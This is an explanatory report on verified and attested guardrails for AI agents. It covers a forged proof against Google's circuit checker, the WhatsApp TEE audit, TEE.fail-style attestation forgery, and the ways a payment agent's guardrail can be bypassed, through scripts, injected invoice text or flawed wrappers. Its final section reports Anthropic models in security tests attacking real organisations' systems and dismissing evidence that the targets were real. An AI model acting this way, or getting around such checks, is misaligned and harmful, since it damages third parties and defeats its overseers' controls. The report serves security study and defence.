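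Ryan's secret input passed because the checking program had two faults, not because Ryan had found a better quantum circuit. The input contained about 6 million Toffoli operations, and no quantum computer could have run it as a circuit.

The first was that the program did not check that its private input was well formed. Google had turned off some of Rust's safety checks, presumably because checks that run millions of times add to the computation needed to produce a proof. Malformed input could then make the program perform operations without counting them. Rust doesn't define what happens in such a case, so the effect depended on the compiled binary, and a reviewer could not have worked it out from the source code alone.

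The checking program also failed to enforce the rule that gates in a real quantum circuit must be reversible. Because of this rule, a circuit can't simply erase an intermediate result to free the qubits that hold it. The program allowed operations that did this, which made the arithmetic much easier. Even so, Ryan's first working version needed 1,288 qubits, and Ryan had to improve the arithmetic itself to get below Google's 1,175.

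A specialist would have been suspicious of a circuit that did this arithmetic with no Toffoli gates. But Ryan could have chosen any gate limit, and a proof that claimed two million gates would have looked like ordinary progress.

SP1 had worked correctly. The public program had run on some private input, finished without an error and reported those limits. The mistake was to conclude that a quantum circuit within those limits existed. Of the four statements at the start, the first was true and the second was false, because the program did not do what Google's paper said it did. In other cases the proof system itself is at fault. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) describes six systems, not including SP1, in which an attacker could make the verifier accept a false statement about what a program had computed.

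### The patch and the rebuilt circuit

Google fixed the program, and its revised paper of 17 April contains new proofs for the same two circuits, with a new verification key. Google's scientific claim was always sound, but the original proofs were no longer good evidence for it, because Ryan had forged a proof that the same verifier accepted without having such a circuit. Anyone who still uses the old verifier and key will accept the forged proof despite the patch, so users need to know which key to stop trusting.

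Ryan credits the discovery entirely to Google's decision to publish the simulator and clear instructions for producing proofs. A secret checking program would have had the same faults, but outsiders would have had little chance of finding them.

Better evidence for Google's claim arrived on 1 June, when Schrottenloher (2026) described two circuits that need similar resources to Google's in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* and released the code. One uses 1,192 qubits and about 2.4 million Toffoli gates, and the other uses 1,446 qubits and about 1.9 million. Both need slightly more qubits than Google's circuits but fewer gates. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, confirmed that the key ideas were the same and explained that Schrottenloher had worked them out from Google's earlier papers. Readers no longer need to rely on Google's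 checking program to see that such circuits are possible.

Gidney concluded that zero-knowledge proofs were the wrong way to share this kind of research, partly because announcing a secret solution draws people to the problem. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports on an open competition that began in late May. By 26 July, its best circuit used 1,151 qubits and about 1.3 million Toffoli gates. The competition's task was slightly easier than the full attack, but a version adapted to the attack used 1,162 qubits and about 1.7 million gates, still below Google's limits.

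The proof gives only upper bounds, so Google's circuits may use fewer resources than the published limits. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) has to compare its circuits with those limits because the actual resource counts for Google's circuits are still secret.

### Searching for a pass

The competition used Google's method of generating 9,024 tests from the circuit, and added checks that the circuit cleans up after itself as a quantum computer requires. Participants still found ways to improve their scores without improving their circuits. A change that has no effect on what a circuit does still produces new test inputs, so they could try variants until one avoided the inputs on which the circuit failed or used more gates. Of 400 accepted changes, 19 consisted mainly of this search, and about half of the accepted changes that Long and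 colleagues audited included some of it.

The adapted version of the best circuit was wrong on about 0.19% of 100,000 random inputs, and Long and colleagues detected no difference between its error rate and the original's. A circuit with that error rate would pass 9,024 random tests only about once in 30 million attempts, yet the original had passed them all.

This is consistent with Google's guarantee, which allows errors on up to 1% of inputs. Hiding a 1% error rate in this way would take more than 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make. But passing all 9,024 tests is weaker evidence than it sounds when the person submitting the circuit can keep trying.

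### Public program, private input

Proof-of-Guardrail has the same basic structure as Google's proof.

| Part | Google's claim | Proof-of-Guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Public program | Circuit simulator and cost counter | Wrapper containing the guardrail |
| Private input | Quantum circuit | Developer's agent |
| Identifier of the program | Verification key | Measurement |
| Output that users check | Cost limits and a hash of the circuit | Hash of the reply, usually with the message |
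| Evidence | Zero-knowledge proof | Signed attestation |

In both systems, the party making the claim supplies a private input that the people relying on the result never see. The public program therefore has to treat that input as potentially hostile. Jin and colleagues warned that a flaw in their wrapper could let the private agent bypass the guardrail, and Ryan's proof demonstrates the same kind of failure in a different system.

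The tampering tests on Proof-of-Guardrail would not have revealed such a flaw, because exploiting it involves no tampering. Ryan did not modify the program and obtained a genuine proof of what it did. The case also shows a limit of the proposal to let developers supply only text, not executable code. Google's private input was only a list of operations for a simulator to read, but malformed data still made the simulator miscount.

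People have more time to find a mistake in Google's program than in an agent's wrapper. Google made one claim about two circuits, and specialists could examine the program for weeks before anyone had to act on the result. Google could then fix the program and prove the claim again. An agent sends replies all day to people who may act on them immediately, and fixing its wrapper doesn't help a customer who has already followed bad advice. The wrapper also has to handle new messages, and often web pages, from people other than the developer, so more people can try to exploit a flaw.

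Outsiders can also check Google's claim in ways they can't check a private agent. Schrottenloher could build similar circuits because the mathematical problem is public, and if Google releases its own circuits, anyone can compare them with the published hashes and count the gates. A user can't reconstruct a developer's secret instructions from the agent's replies, and someone who built a similar agent would learn little about how the original behaves.

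The two programs differ most in what they are meant to measure. A run has an exact number of Toffoli gates, which a corrected program can count perfectly. The 9,024 tests also support a statistical guarantee, because the program draws its inputs at random from the kind the circuit has to handle. A guardrail has neither advantage, because harm is often a matter of judgement and benchmark results may not carry over to an operator's own traffic. It would make mistakes even if its wrapper had no bugs.

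## WhatsApp Private Processing and TEE.fail: what attestation takes for granted

Ryan obtained a misleading proof by exploiting mistakes in a public program. An attestation can mislead even if the measured program has no mistakes, because the platform does not measure everything that affects the program and the user has to trust the underlying hardware. Trail of Bits gives several examples in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, an April 2026 post about an AI service for WhatsApp.

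WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, so its owner, Meta, cannot read users' messages. That makes AI features difficult, because a language model has to read a conversation to summarise it. In April 2025, Meta announced in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* that it would run such features inside TEEs. Meta promises in its white paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp*, that sharing messages with the service "does not make them available to Meta, WhatsApp, or anyone else".

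### How the service works

A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines, or simulated computers, under the control of a hypervisor. Whoever controls the hypervisor can normally read everything inside them. Meta uses AMD processors with a TEE technology called SEV-SNP, which encrypts each virtual machine's memory with its own key and keeps the hypervisor out. A virtual machine protected this way is called a *confidential virtual machine*. Some of Meta's also use Nvidia H100 GPUs, which have their own protected mode.

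Three kinds of confidential virtual machine share the work. The Orchestrator receives the request, the LLM Predictor writes the summary, and the Output Guard uses another model to check it. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, the full audit report, describe how a phone connects:

1. The phone sends its request through a relay run by the company Fastly. The relay hides the phone's network address, which makes it harder for Meta to direct a chosen user to a compromised machine.
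2. The Orchestrator returns an attestation containing its measurement and a hash of the public key that it will use for the encrypted connection.
3. The phone checks AMD's signature. It also checks that Cloudflare, another outside company, has recorded the measurement in a public log.
4. If either check fails, the phone closes the connection without sending any messages.

The phone checks only the Orchestrator, which checks the other two. A user's evidence that the Output Guard ran therefore depends on the Orchestrator doing its checks properly.

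The phone also accepts any approved image in the log, whereas a user of Proof-of-Guardrail checks for a single expected measurement. Meta publishes the images so that researchers can look for malicious code. Hess and colleagues call this standard "eventual transparency", which allows malicious code to run for a while as long as somebody is likely to find it later.

### The audit

Six Trail of Bits consultants examined the system in February 2025, before its launch. They had the source code and access to the machines, and they treated Meta's own engineers as possible attackers. Their final report is dated 26 August 2025. The next day, the security company NCC Group published *Public Report* (2025), which covers its own assessment of the message summaries.

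Hess and colleagues found no indication that Meta could see users' data during processing or that the service kept it afterwards. But they identified 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Four of those eight could have allowed a compromised system to send a phone a convincing attestation.

#### Configuration loaded after the measurement

When one of the virtual machines started, it read configuration files from a disk that the host server supplied. The platform had already measured the machine's image, and that measurement did not include the disk. Meta assumed these files could only adjust settings, but one of them could make the machine load different code. A Meta engineer with access to the host could have used that file to record messages.

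The phone would have received a valid AMD signature and the measurement of an approved image. Both would have been genuine, since the image had not changed. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of these settings, with values of at most 50 characters and no unusual symbols.

#### Hardware tables left out of the measurement

The host also supplied ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. These tables can contain small programs that run as the operating system starts and can read and change memory. The measurement didn't cover the tables, so a malicious hypervisor could have added tables of its own. The phone would again have received the correct measurement and a valid signature.

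Meta replaced the program that starts the virtual machine. The new one compares the tables with an expected hash, and the measurement now covers that hash.

#### A patch level taken from the firmware's own report

AMD releases updates to fix security flaws in its processors' firmware, and the phone was supposed to reject machines without these updates. The phone read the patch level from the attestation report, which the firmware itself writes. An attacker who had taken over old firmware could therefore have made it report a newer patch level.

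AMD also records the patch level in the certificate for the key that signs the report. Compromised firmware can't alter that certificate or use the key for a newer level. The phone would have received a report listing an up-to-date level and a certificate listing an old one, but it did not compare them. This is the only one of the four cases in which the phone already had evidence of the problem. WhatsApp now compares the two levels, and the app contains the minimum levels it will accept.

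#### Attestations that never went stale

Each attestation tied a measurement to one server's public key but contained nothing from the current connection. The server, or anyone who obtained its private key, could therefore use the same attestation for any number of phones. The phone's check depended on the measured program still being the one using the key.

An attacker who broke into a single machine once could have posed as WhatsApp's service indefinitely, from an ordinary computer with no TEE. The phone would have received a genuine attestation of an approved image, and its connection would have been secured with the matching key. Meta fixed this by including a nonce, a new random number from the phone, in every attestation.

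### What Meta fixed

Hess and colleagues reviewed Meta's fixes in April and May 2025.

| Severity | Resolved | Partly resolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Medium | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Informational | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 16 | 4 | 8 |

Two of the resolved issues concerned checks that did not work as intended. According to Meta's design documents, the Orchestrator verified attestations from the Nvidia GPUs, but the auditors found that the system neither produced nor checked any. Another check compared private files, such as the models' weights, with their published hashes. When the auditors altered a file, the check reported an error, but the main service started anyway. IronFleet's build tool similarly treated a crashed prover as a success.

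Meta gave a reason for each of the eight issues it left unresolved. One was that an observer might learn something from the length of an encrypted reply. Meta said this would take a sophisticated attack and reveal very little. The auditors also noted that Cloudflare and Meta could together rewrite the log's history, and Meta answered that this would require two separate companies to cooperate.

The two high-severity issues that Meta only partly resolved matter more. One is that outsiders can't rebuild the virtual machine images from public source code. At the time of the audit, someone at Meta manually compiled the program that starts the machine. The auditors thought a single engineer could have added malicious code that nobody was ever likely to find. Meta now builds its components from recorded sources or checks them against recorded hashes, which helps its own staff detect tampering.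 Outside researchers still have to examine the finished images, which is much harder than reading source code.

The other issue is which processors the phone trusts. The phone originally accepted an attestation from any AMD processor, regardless of who owned it. Signing keys from compromised processors were available online, and AMD was still issuing certificates for those chips. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in Cloudflare's log. It considers this sufficient for now and plans to add a cryptographic check later. But outsiders can't confirm that the listed processors are intact, or that Meta has them.

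Trail of Bits concludes that the problems were gaps in implementation and deployment, not fundamental flaws in the TEE model, and expects other teams to make the same mistakes. The conclusion is right for the four cases above. AMD's platform measured what it was designed to measure, and Meta could fix the faults in its own software. The conclusion is less convincing on which processors to trust, because that problem starts with processors leaking their keys. Meta's software can restrict which chips a phone accepts, but it can't prevent the leaks.

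The nonce establishes that an attestation is new, but the phone also needs to know that the attestation came from the machine that will receive the messages. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported research on this type of connection led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. An attacker could divert a phone to a compromised machine while the phone verified a legitimate one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. SC Media lists Private Processing among the affected systems.

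### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to a server. They used an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and the memory and records the data passing between them. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. *Poster*, a summary that Chuang, Seto and colleagues wrote for a 2026 conference, puts the cost of their equipment at under $1,000.

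TEE.fail extracted an attestation key from an Intel server that had every security update. Anyone with this key could sign an attestation for any program on any computer, without using a TEE. A user who checked the forgery would find a valid chain of certificates leading back to Intel, the highest trust status, and whatever measurement the forger had chosen.

On AMD's newest server processors, the researchers extracted signing keys from a program running inside a confidential virtual machine, but they do not report extracting AMD's attestation key. Even without the attestation key, an attacker with one stolen server key could have impersonated Private Processing if WhatsApp had not fixed its reusable attestations.

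These processors always encrypt the same data at the same address into the same text, so somebody watching the memory traffic can recognise repetitions and learn from them. This broke the assumption that encryption would hide the contents of memory from such an observer. Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers had stronger memory protection but supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. The designers of the server version gave up some of that protection to support up to a terabyte.

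TEE.fail also undermined Nvidia's GPU attestation, which depends on a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. Chuang and colleagues presented an attestation from another computer's GPU as their own, then ran a language-model application that passed Nvidia's check without any TEE protection. When a guardrail is itself a language model, the GPU's attestation can't show which model ran if the operator can forge the virtual machine's attestation.

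### What the chip makers promise

Intel and AMD responded that their products' security guarantees don't cover physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) adds that AMD does not plan to provide mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a software update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory.

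The companies had published this limit beforehand. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, explains that users must trust whoever hosts the machine not to attack it physically, and argues that the recent attacks show it was wise to exclude physical attacks from what the technology defends against. That exclusion is reasonable for a business that rents machines from a large cloud company and worries mainly about other customers or hacked software.

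The assumption that people with physical access to the machine won't attack it is a poor fit for services that use a TEE so that users don't have to trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues found many such services among blockchain networks, where anyone with a valid attestation could often join with a machine kept anywhere. They broke the guarantees of several, including an Ethereum service that handles millions of dollars a month. A developer who ran an attested guardrail on their own server would pose the same problem, because they would have physical access to the machine and be the person whose honesty the user wanted to check.

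### Attacks since TEE.fail

Physical attacks have become more practical since then. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., September 2026) describes a small, cheap device that blocks some writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. Encryption does not prevent this, because the old data still decrypts correctly and the processor cannot tell that it is out of date. Phones running WhatsApp had a similar problem with old attestations, but Meta could fix that in software.

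De Meulemeester and colleagues used the DDRop interposer to forge attestations on Intel machines, and they could also use it to interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD. Earlier interposers for this kind of memory were bulky and had to slow it down, which made them easier to notice. DDRop runs at full speed and takes minutes to install.

Some recent attacks do not require physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP in which a malicious hypervisor can read and change protected memory or forge valid attestation reports. The processor's start-up checks pass even though critical memory protections are not in place. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports using software alone to extract the secret from which an older generation of AMD server chips derived their attestation keys. *SKYFALL* also attacks AMD's confidential virtual machines, through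 a processor side channel of the kind that seL4's proofs do not cover.

These results weaken the argument that physical security is enough. A data centre can keep strangers away from the memory, but its staff control the hypervisor, and an attacker who broke into its systems might control it too. Updates can sometimes fix software flaws, but *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that removing the weakness behind TEE.fail requires changes to the processor's encryption hardware.

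### Showing where a machine is

Most recent defences try to establish who has the machine. An ordinary attestation identifies the processor model, its firmware and the software it loaded, but not where the machine is. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* points out that an attestation looks the same whether the server is in a large data centre or a garage. Flashbots, which runs services for Ethereum, wants cloud companies to vouch for their machines in a form that users can check.

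Intel proposes Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the data centre's owner signs a statement that a particular machine belongs to it. The statement identifies the machine by a number that also appears in the machine's attestations, and the user checks that the two numbers match. If the owner sells the machine, a factory reset gives it a new number, so the old endorsement no longer applies. The scheme depends on the owner keeping an accurate inventory, and it provides no evidence about the hypervisor.

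*Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes a more demanding scheme, Data Center Execution Assurance, designed by Flashbots and its collaborators. It adds a second attestation from a TPM (a security chip or its virtual equivalent) that the data centre's operator vouches for. The TPM and the TEE record some of the same measurements, so a user can compare them to detect someone who combines evidence from a genuine cloud machine with evidence from a machine at home. The researchers have a prototype on Google Cloud, but the method works only where the cloud provider gives customers access to a suitable TPM.

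A separate alliance, also named Proof of Cloud, relies on people to verify that particular machines are under a provider's control. A 2026 post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, reports that the alliance had not yet opened its planned public register. The post also compares what the main providers' attestations show about who runs the machine.

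| Provider | Who vouches for the software | Does the provider vouch for the machine? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | AWS | Yes, in the same signature |
| Microsoft Azure | Intel or AMD, and Microsoft | Yes, in a separate chain of certificates |
| Google Cloud's confidential virtual machines | Intel or AMD | No, though Google was reportedly working on it |
| Independent hosts such as OVH | Intel or AMD | No |

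At the time of the post, Intel had not released the tools for its endorsements, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD. The blockchain networks that responded publicly to the attacks either already restricted who could run a machine or began to do so as a result. That reduces the risk, but users have to trust whoever decides which machines to admit.

Other defences are more modest. AMD's current firmware checks for one kind of memory attack at start-up and records the check in the attestation, but according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, a later interposer evaded this check. For WhatsApp, Hess and colleagues recommended locked enclosures with tamper-evident seals, outside inspections, and switches that cut the power if somebody opens a server. They also suggested newer AMD processors, because nobody had yet published a cheap key-extraction attack on them. TEE.fail appeared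 two months after their final report and affected even newer processors, although it used a different technique.

As of late 2026, a user who receives an attestation from an Intel or AMD server still needs another reason to believe that nobody has tampered with the machine. An endorsement from a well-guarded data centre is a good reason, but relying on it makes the data centre's owner part of the trusted computing base.

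### What carries over to Nitro Enclaves

Proof-of-Guardrail uses AWS Nitro Enclaves, and neither TEE.fail nor DDRop reports an attack on them. The two papers' methods for forging Intel attestations would not carry over directly, because AWS signs Nitro attestations with its own key. A developer who rents a server from AWS can't attach a device to its memory, and can't use a key extracted from their own Intel server to produce a document that traces back to AWS's root certificate. A valid Nitro attestation is therefore also evidence that the enclave is running at AWS, which an ordinary Intel or AMD attestation doesn't provide.

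Protection against a hostile AWS insider is weaker. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Nitro lacks the kind of memory encryption that Intel and AMD use and does not protect against an insider with physical access. Such a person would not need to defeat encryption the way the TEE.fail researchers did. Users of Proof-of-Guardrail therefore depend on AWS's controls over its own staff.

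The WhatsApp findings apply only partly to Nitro. The hardware tables and the firmware's false patch level mattered because Meta controlled the host and the system was supposed to protect phones from Meta. AWS controls the host in Nitro, so a similar attack would require a dishonest or compromised AWS rather than a dishonest developer.

The other two problems can arise on any TEE, because they depend on how developers build their service. AWS's measurement of an enclave's image doesn't cover anything the enclave loads afterward, such as a settings file or, in Proof-of-Guardrail, the private agent itself. The optional nonce in AWS's attestation document helps only if the user's software sends a new one each time and checks that the document contains it.

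Jin and colleagues' general design would also work on other TEEs, and a developer might choose one to avoid AWS's prices. If the developer ran the wrapper on an Intel server at home, the attestation could still contain a correct measurement and a valid signature. But the developer would have the physical access that TEE.fail requires, and the user could not tell from the attestation whether the server was in a data centre.

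## Where an agent with a proven guardrail can still fail

Forging an attestation usually requires physical access to a server or a flaw in its processor. Most failures of verified and attested software required neither, and came instead from the rules, from code that nobody had proved or measured, or from a false assumption about the program's environment.

The table lists ten places where a failure can enter, each with an example case and its counterpart in an agent. "Documented" means somebody has observed the problem in an agent or in a test of one. "Known risk" means researchers have described the weakness in a real design, but nobody has reported a failure. "Inferred" means only the analogy supports it.

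| Where the failure enters | Case that shows it | Counterpart in an agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy | IronFleet's specification had no rule about repeated requests | The rules omit something the user needs | Documented |
| The verdict | A quantum circuit with a known error rate passed all 9,024 tests | The guardrail approves something harmful | Documented |
| Actions outside the check | lean-zip's archive reader had no theorems and could crash | The agent acts through a script or tool that the guardrail does not inspect | Documented |
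| Inputs loaded after measurement | WhatsApp's servers read unmeasured files that could change their code | Private instructions or settings change what the agent does | Known risk |
| Outside models and tools | WhatsApp's service never checked its GPUs' attestations | Another model gives the verdict, or a directory returns the wrong account | Known risk |
| The wrapper program | Google's checking program miscounted malformed input | The wrapper misreads the guardrail's answer | Documented |
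| Compilers and proof tools | A version of CompCert wrote "and" for "nand" | The compiled guardrail differs from the source that people reviewed | Inferred |
| Hardware and its operator | TEE.fail extracted a key that could sign for any program | The developer forges proof of a guardrail that never ran | Inferred |
| The assumed surroundings | Chapar's proof assumed that no message arrives twice | The agent treats a live system as a simulation | Documented, with no guardrail proof involved |
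| What readers take the proof to mean | Cryspen's status table listed unchecked proofs as complete | Users read "the guardrail ran" as "the agent is safe" | Inferred |

### A payment, from email to bank

Suppose a small business owner asks an agent to pay a printing company's $1,800 invoice, which arrived by email. The agent reads the email, looks up the printer's account number in a supplier directory, and sends the payment through the bank. An attested wrapper sits between the agent and these three tools. It rejects any payment above $2,000, then uses a language model to check whether the payment matches the owner's request.

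Suppose also that the attestation covers hashes of all three calls, their results and the guardrail's verdicts. This attestation covers more than Proof-of-Guardrail's does and is closer to the log that KNOX keeps. The owner checks the signature, measurement and hashes, and finds them all correct.

| Step | What the owner knows from the proof | What the owner still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Read the email | Which text reached the wrapper | Whether the printer wrote it |
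| Look up the account | Which number the directory returned | Whether that number is the printer's |
| Send the payment | Which payment the guardrail approved, and under which cap | Whether the approval was right, and whether the agent made any other payments |

### The rules and the verdict

The cap does not prevent duplicate payments. If the bank's confirmation gets lost, the agent may send the payment again, and the wrapper may approve it again because each payment is below $2,000. The owner would then have paid the printer twice, with a valid proof for each payment.

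*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language that can prevent this. Agenra counts each call against a limit before the tool runs, so failed calls count too, and a limit of one payment allows only one attempt. Lean proofs cover the core of the system, but the application's developer still has to choose the limits and write the other rules.

The paper's main example shows how easily a policy can omit a necessary rule, even for a small task. An agent has to send Alice the public parts of a private report exactly once. The original policy required the text to be public and the recipient to be Alice, but this would also have let the agent send her unrelated public text. A further rule required the text to come from the tool that removes private fields. An attacker's document could still pass through that tool, so the policy also needed a rule about the tool's input.

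*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) measured how much can go wrong when a guardrail follows its rules exactly. LeanGuard checks each tool call against a policy written in Lean. The researchers proved that every call it allows satisfies the policy under a separate mathematical definition of what the rules mean. Adding an execution proof would give a user good evidence for the first two of the four statements, that the program ran and that it satisfies its specification.

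The researchers tested LeanGuard on customer-service tasks with five language models. Without LeanGuard, the agents made at least 33 calls that changed something in violation of the policy. With it, they made none. A language model also judged each episode against the benchmark's full written policy. It found violations in 9.7% of episodes without LeanGuard and 5.6% with it, or 6.5% when LeanGuard explained its refusals to the agent.

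Some of the remaining violations were not real. In 18 cases, the judge objected to switching on roaming for a customer's phone, although LeanGuard had evidence that the phone was abroad. Others involved requirements that nobody had written in Lean, since the 45 formal rules cover only what a check on tool calls can enforce. The 6.5% therefore includes both mistaken objections by the judge and real violations that happened while the proved guardrail was working correctly.

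A stricter policy can block legitimate actions along with harmful ones. A read-only policy, for example, would prevent an agent from paying the wrong supplier by blocking all payments. On a second benchmark, a policy that let agents read certain records but change nothing reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. It also reduced the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%.

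The owner would know that the language model's verdict on the payment was "allow", but not whether that verdict was right. Guardrails trained on chat are built to detect harmful text, and a payment contains little of it. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of a command that deletes every file. Llama Guard's verdict depends on the text around the command, not on the deletion being irreversible.

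To assess the payment properly, the model would need the owner's request, the invoice and the lookup result as input. But an outsider wrote the invoice, and it could contain text meant to manipulate the model.

### Payments that bypass the check

The agent might also be able to pay without calling the payment tool. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) notes that guardrails attached to an agent's tools cover only the actions the agent declares. If the agent writes and runs a script that contacts the bank, the guardrail may never inspect the payment.

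Kairos instead runs the whole agent in a virtual machine and inspects every file change and network request that leaves it, whether a tool or a script produced it. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against planted instructions, attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time without Kairos and 2.7% with it. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before.

A written policy decides the clear cases and, by default, a language model decides the rest. When the researchers had Kairos refuse all the unclear cases instead, agents completed only 42.7% of legitimate tasks, with no clear reduction in successful attacks. Kairos makes the check much harder to get around, but an unusual payment would still depend on a model's judgement.

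*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a signed record of an agent's actions and separates what cryptography guarantees from what depends on how people set up the system. Signatures and hashes can show that nobody altered the record, but not that it is complete. Rhodes and Kang address this by letting only one component hold the credentials for making lasting changes. In the example, only the wrapper would have the bank password. The owner could not confirm this from the attestation, which describes the wrapper but not any other copies of the password.

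A tool policy can have gaps. According to OSV's *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4* (2026), versions of OpenClaw before 2026.4.20 could leave an agent with access to some bundled tools that the operator's policy should have denied. Proof-of-Guardrail uses OpenClaw as its agent, but the flaw was in OpenClaw's own tool policy, not in the guardrail that Jin and colleagues added.

A check on tool calls can also miss harm in the agent's replies to the user. LeanGuard does not inspect these replies, though Proof-of-Guardrail does. In customer-service and travel tests where the harm lay in the reply, attacks succeeded in 41.0% of episodes without LeanGuard and 30.2% with it. The payment wrapper has the same gap, so the agent could tell the owner that it had paid the printer when it had not.

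### Settings, directories and confirmations

If the wrapper reads its spending limit from a settings file after the platform has measured it, the measurement doesn't cover the $2,000 limit. The developer's private instructions are also unmeasured. They could include one to add a $100 service fee to every payment, which would bring this one to $1,900, still below the limit. The owner could see the higher figure in the payment record, but not the instruction that caused it.

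Some rules depend on the task, so they can't be set until the task is known. In Agenra, the application turns each user's request into a set of permissions before the agent starts. It also computes a hash of its interpretation of the request, which helps an auditor identify that interpretation later. Shivakumar and colleagues state that the hash does not show that the interpretation was correct.

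The directory is outside the wrapper too. Shivakumar and colleagues warn that a compromised directory can return the wrong address while the monitor correctly follows its rule. In the payment example, if the directory listed the wrong account, the wrapper would approve a transfer to it and the attestation would accurately record that account's number. If an outside company ran the model that judges payments, the owner would also have to trust that the company used the right model.

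Asking the owner to confirm the payment would help only if the system records the answer correctly. LeanGuard can require a confirmation that matches the exact action and works only once, but its proofs do not cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of consent. In the tests, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen, and it sometimes recorded a confirmation incorrectly. If an owner wrote "yes, that's the right invoice", the agent might take this as permission to pay it.

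### The wrapper, the compiler and the machine

The wrapper also has to act correctly on the model's answer. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents call a language model and use the result. At 82% of them, the program had checks both before and after the call. Only 5.3% met all the requirements the researchers considered necessary.

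Deciding what is necessary is partly a matter of opinion. The researchers had AI agents derive the requirements from a description of each call's purpose, without seeing the code, and human reviewers checked the results. But they also tested some of the consequences by running the software. Of 60 security weaknesses they traced through the programs, 38 took effect, and small changes to the code stopped all 38.

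One example is STORM, a research agent that uses a model to judge whether a user's topic is appropriate. The program rejects the topic only if the model's answer begins with "No". If the model outputs "no" in lower case or declines to answer, the program approves the topic. The investment filter has much the same flaw, because it doesn't account for capital letters.

If the payment wrapper had STORM's flaw, it would send the transfer even if the model declined to assess it, and the proof would still be genuine. Somebody could find this flaw by reading the wrapper's public code, but they couldn't check the developer's private instructions that way.

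Compilers and proof tools are less of a worry for this payment. A compiler that got the comparison between $1,800 and $2,000 wrong would probably break many other programs, and somebody would notice. CompCert's "nand" error survived because programs rarely use that instruction. A guardrail with many complicated rules might be more exposed to compiler errors. The Agenra researchers list Lean's compiler and runtime among the components they trust.

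LeanGuard's developers use a script that rejects any theorem with an unfinished proof or a nonstandard axiom. The script would have caught the six unfinished proofs for SP1's load instructions, but not the theorem for SLTI, which was empty because its assumptions contradicted each other.

A hardware failure would do the most damage to the evidence. Every other problem leaves the owner with some true information, such as which account number the directory returned. But if the developer had extracted an attestation key from their own Intel server, they could invent the calls, results and verdicts, and the owner would have no reliable information about the payment.

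### Four tests that reached real systems

The agent also relies on a description of its surroundings that may be false. Suppose a developer tests the payment agent on a dummy bank, with a guardrail that permits almost anything, and somebody then connects the agent to a real bank. The attestation would still identify the guardrail correctly, but a policy that was harmless in testing would now be dangerous.

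Four incidents at Anthropic, none involving a guardrail proof, show what can happen when an agent has a false description of its surroundings. They occurred in cybersecurity tests built by an outside company, in which a model had to break into a machine and retrieve secret information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected.

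Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July, after a review of 141,006 test runs. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth and published a fuller assessment of the first three.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Mostly explained them as part of the simulation |
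| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, in four runs | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| An internal research model | Broke into other organisations' systems | Looked for evidence and misread it, but later realised the truth and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |

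In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models had received false information and seemed to believe it. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It now attributes the behaviour partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing.

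The evidence against Mythos 5 is fairly strong. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Researchers also edited the record to make it more obvious that the systems were real, then let the model continue. It mentioned the possibility more often, but its behaviour did not change significantly. Only an unambiguous statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the same route, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

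This is Anthropic's assessment of its own models, and much of it relies on other language models to classify what Claude wrote. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access for a separate investigation.

The comparison with verified software is therefore only partly right. Chapar could not detect that its network could deliver a message twice, whereas the Claude models had plenty of evidence that their assumption was false, and at least one eventually acted on it. The incidents started because the models were given a false description of their surroundings, and they continued because of how the models reasoned.

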